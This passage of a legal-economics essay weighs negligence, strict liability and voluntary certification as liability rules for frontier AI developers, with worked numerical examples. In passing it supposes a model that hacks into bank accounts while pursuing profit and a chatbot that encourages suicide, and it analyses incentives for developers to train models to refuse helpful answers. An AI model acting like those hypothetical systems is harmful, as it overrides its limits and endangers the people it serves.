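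When a threshold is uncertain, firms near it weigh the gain from an action against the chance of a fine. For example, EU competition law exempts some agreements if each firm's market share is below 30%, but officials may measure a market differently from the firms in it. A firm with a 25% share may give up an agreement worth little to it, while a firm with a 35% share may risk a valuable one.

The same could happen with a legal limit on how dangerous a model may be. Suppose the fine is $100 million. A developer whose model is just below the limit has a 20% chance of being fined, so it will release the model only if the release is worth more than $20 million to it. A developer whose model is just above the limit has an 80% chance, so it will release the model only if the release is worth more than $80 million. Less valuable models are therefore held back without the enforcer having to estimate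 their value.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci apply a similar idea to care. Some firms can take precautions more cheaply than others and should take more, but courts usually hold everyone to one standard. When firms know the standard exactly, those with low costs do only what it requires. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that can take precautions at a quarter of the average cost should take twice as much care as the standard requires, but has no reason to. An uncertain standard gives it a reason to do more, because extra care still improves its chances in court. Firms with higher costs take less care, so the level of care varies usefully with cost.

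Firms may also judge what is reasonable partly from their own situation. A developer that can test cheaply may assume that others can too, and so expect courts to require a lot of testing. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci show that this rational guess can bring each firm's level of care closer to what suits its own situation.

The benefit depends on how much uncertainty there is. In one simulation, a little uncertainty raised the total cost of accidents and precautions, a moderate amount brought it almost to the lowest possible level, and a great deal raised it above its level with no uncertainty. Firms may also learn what the law requires, or persuade themselves that it permits whatever is profitable. Frontier AI developers publish their safety frameworks and watch their rivals closely, so they have less need to guess the legal standard from their own costs.

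These models conflict with Schwartzstein and Shleifer less than they seem to. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci assume that every firm operates, so they do not consider whether uncertainty keeps useful products off the market. Lang does consider this, but counts only the firm's own gain as a benefit. That would undervalue a cheap medical chatbot that helps many people but earns little, and overvalue a hurried release that mainly takes customers from a rival. Uncertainty leads developers to release the right AI systems only if their profit is a reasonable guide to the systems' value to society.

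### What strict liability leaves uncertain

Under strict liability, a developer doesn't have to predict what a court will consider reasonable. If victims always sue and win, and the developer can always pay, the developer bears the full cost of its risk and chooses the best level of care. Courts also need to know less about AI, because the developer decides which precautions are worth taking.

Under strict liability, victims may still fail to sue, trace the harm to the right model or collect their damages. The table compares strict liability with a vague negligence standard (full damages and a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points) for the earlier $10 billion disaster. The first column gives the chance that somebody sues and proves causation.

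| Chance of a suit that succeeds on causation | Risk under a vague negligence standard | Risk under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82% | 1% |
| 75% | 0.87% | 1.33% |
| 50% | 0.98% | 2% |
| 25% | 4% | 4% |

Strict liability deters steadily less as suits become less likely to succeed. Negligence keeps more of its deterrent effect until the chance of success falls below about 46%. Below that, the developer takes the same care under both rules.

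The comparison in each row somewhat understates how well strict liability deters, because victims would no longer have to prove that a missing precaution caused the harm. If this raised their chance of winning from 40% to 80%, the developer would run a 1.25% risk under strict liability instead of 2.5% under negligence. Neither rule makes it easier to find a criminal's private copy of an open-weight model. Strict liability also lacks an extra incentive that negligence can provide when a disaster would cost more than the developer can pay, which is that a careful company can escape ruin.

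### Weil's case and Ramakrishnan's reply

Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree largely about what negligence law can cover. Weil argues in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026) that negligence claims depend on showing that the developer failed to take a precaution, while some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases the developer pays nothing under negligence, whereas strict liability would give it a reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

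Economists call this the difference between care and activity. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route to a shop puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call the longer drive careless. Under strict liability, the driver would take the scenic route only if the pleasure were worth the added risk.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. If a developer knows that a model might behave dangerously in ways nobody can prevent, it could have delayed the release as a precaution. This answers Weil's claim that negligence law cannot reach such cases. It is less certain that courts would often go that far, because a jury would have to weigh all of a model's benefits against its remaining dangers, which is much harder than deciding whether a developer should have installed a filter.

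Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. In one example, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner later uses the lessons to steal cryptocurrency. In another, a university carelessly modifies a sound model, which then misdiagnoses a patient. A general rule of strict liability would make the original developer pay in both cases. Developers might respond by withholding useful functions, such as advice on the safe dose of a medicine.

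Weil would correct this with subsidies for AI development that benefits other people. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains its model to answer a particular question. Suppose an answer earns the developer $1, benefits other people by $10 and causes $2 of expected harm. A developer that must pay for the harm will train its model to refuse, even if it receives a large general grant. The subsidy would have to reward that kind of answer, and officials would need a great deal of expertise to administer it.

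The objection is strongest for everyday uses, where most answers help and the harm is limited, and weaker for the decision to release a model that might cause a catastrophe. Suppose the model would earn its developer $50 million and cause $100 million of expected harm despite every reasonable precaution. If it would bring other people $80 million of benefit, society would gain from its release, but strict liability would stop it. If it would bring them only $20 million, society would lose, but the developer would release it under negligence law unless a court would call the release itself careless. Neither rule is right in both cases, and nobody has reliable estimates of the benefits or the harms.

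Lawmakers could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen without human help. Ramakrishnan doubts that they could draw the line clearly. A model that attacks power stations by itself may be abnormally dangerous, but a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated software could help both attackers and defenders. Classifying the second model would require the same weighing of risks and benefits that negligence law already involves. Such models would also become harder to call abnormal as more developers built them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes activities in common use from this kind of strict liability.

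The Future of Life Institute's model bill partly avoids the problem by basing strict liability on catastrophic harm instead of a list of capabilities. A developer would be strictly liable for a disaster but not for a bad medical answer. Some of Ramakrishnan's objection would remain, because an open-weight model that helped one attacker might also have helped thousands of defenders.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. Under both strict liability and Ramakrishnan's proposal to send such cases straight to a jury, the family would not have to prove what the developer did wrong. He argues that such behaviour is usually evidence of carelessness, so the two rules would often give the same result. Under his proposal, the developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

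Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law can also discourage useful releases, because courts make mistakes and even a successful defence costs money. He thinks judges should perhaps dismiss many weak misuse claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that nobody could reasonably call it careless. This would protect useful models, but if judges dismissed claims too readily, victims would lose before they could obtain the developer's documents.

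### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models. The government would supervise the private bodies and could withdraw their licences.

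Under the plan, developers could read a list of requirements in advance instead of guessing what a court might consider reasonable. The plan could also make testing less risky, because a certified developer that found a dangerous capability would have less reason to fear that a victim of misuse would later show the test report to a jury. But the developer might still avoid a test that could make it lose its certificate, so the certifier would have to choose the tests.

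The protection would not cover every kind of harm. A criminal who asks for a computer worm is clearly misusing the model, but the money-making model that hacked into bank accounts arguably malfunctioned. Lawyers would probably argue about the boundary between misuse and malfunction instead of reasonable care, and vague instructions to capable agents would make that argument harder to settle.

Developers would be free to stay out of the scheme, so the less they had to fear from the lawsuits it replaced, the looser its limit would have to be. Suppose that the whole risk in the $10 billion example comes from misuse, that certification costs nothing and that a certificate removes all liability. If victims always sued and could prove causation, the developer would accept a limit as strict as about 0.7%. If they succeeded only a quarter of the time, it would refuse any limit stricter than about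 1.5%. A voluntary safe harbour is therefore a poor remedy where victims have little chance of winning.

Certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient, as Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to do under Anthropic's draft bill. Suppose leniency brings a certifier another $10 million a year in fees, and the government has a 5% chance each year of noticing and withdrawing a licence worth $100 million. Leniency then costs the certifier $5 million a year on average, so it is still profitable. The government could inspect more often, assign certifiers to developers or make certifiers liable for careless approvals, but all of these would need officials who could recognise a bad evaluation before a disaster revealed it.

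Private bodies could probably update their criteria faster than a legislature could amend a statute, but they would still need time to notice a new danger, design a test and apply it. If a developer discovered the danger first, negligence law would require it to respond at once, whereas a safe harbour might protect it until the criteria changed. Ball would withhold protection from reckless or deceitful developers, including any that knowingly ignored a grave danger, but a developer that had merely been slow to investigate might keep its protection. Certificates could require developers to report new dangers and could expire after a major change to the model.

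Once a developer had its certificate, extra care would no longer reduce its liability for misuse. In the illustration, a developer whose certificate allowed a 2% risk would run exactly 2%. Compared with a 1% risk, this would save the developer $69 million and add $100 million of expected harm. If only a quarter of suits succeeded, the developer would run a 4% risk without the certificate, so the certificate might still be an improvement. Reputation and the remaining liability for malfunctions would also give the developer some reason to take more care than the certificate required.

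A certificate could instead reduce damages or require victims to produce stronger evidence of carelessness. Either change would leave developers some reason to exceed the minimum standard, and would preserve some liability if the certifier made a mistake. Developers would also gain less from certification, so fewer might volunteer. A legislature could make certification compulsory, but that would turn Ball's voluntary bargain into ordinary regulation.
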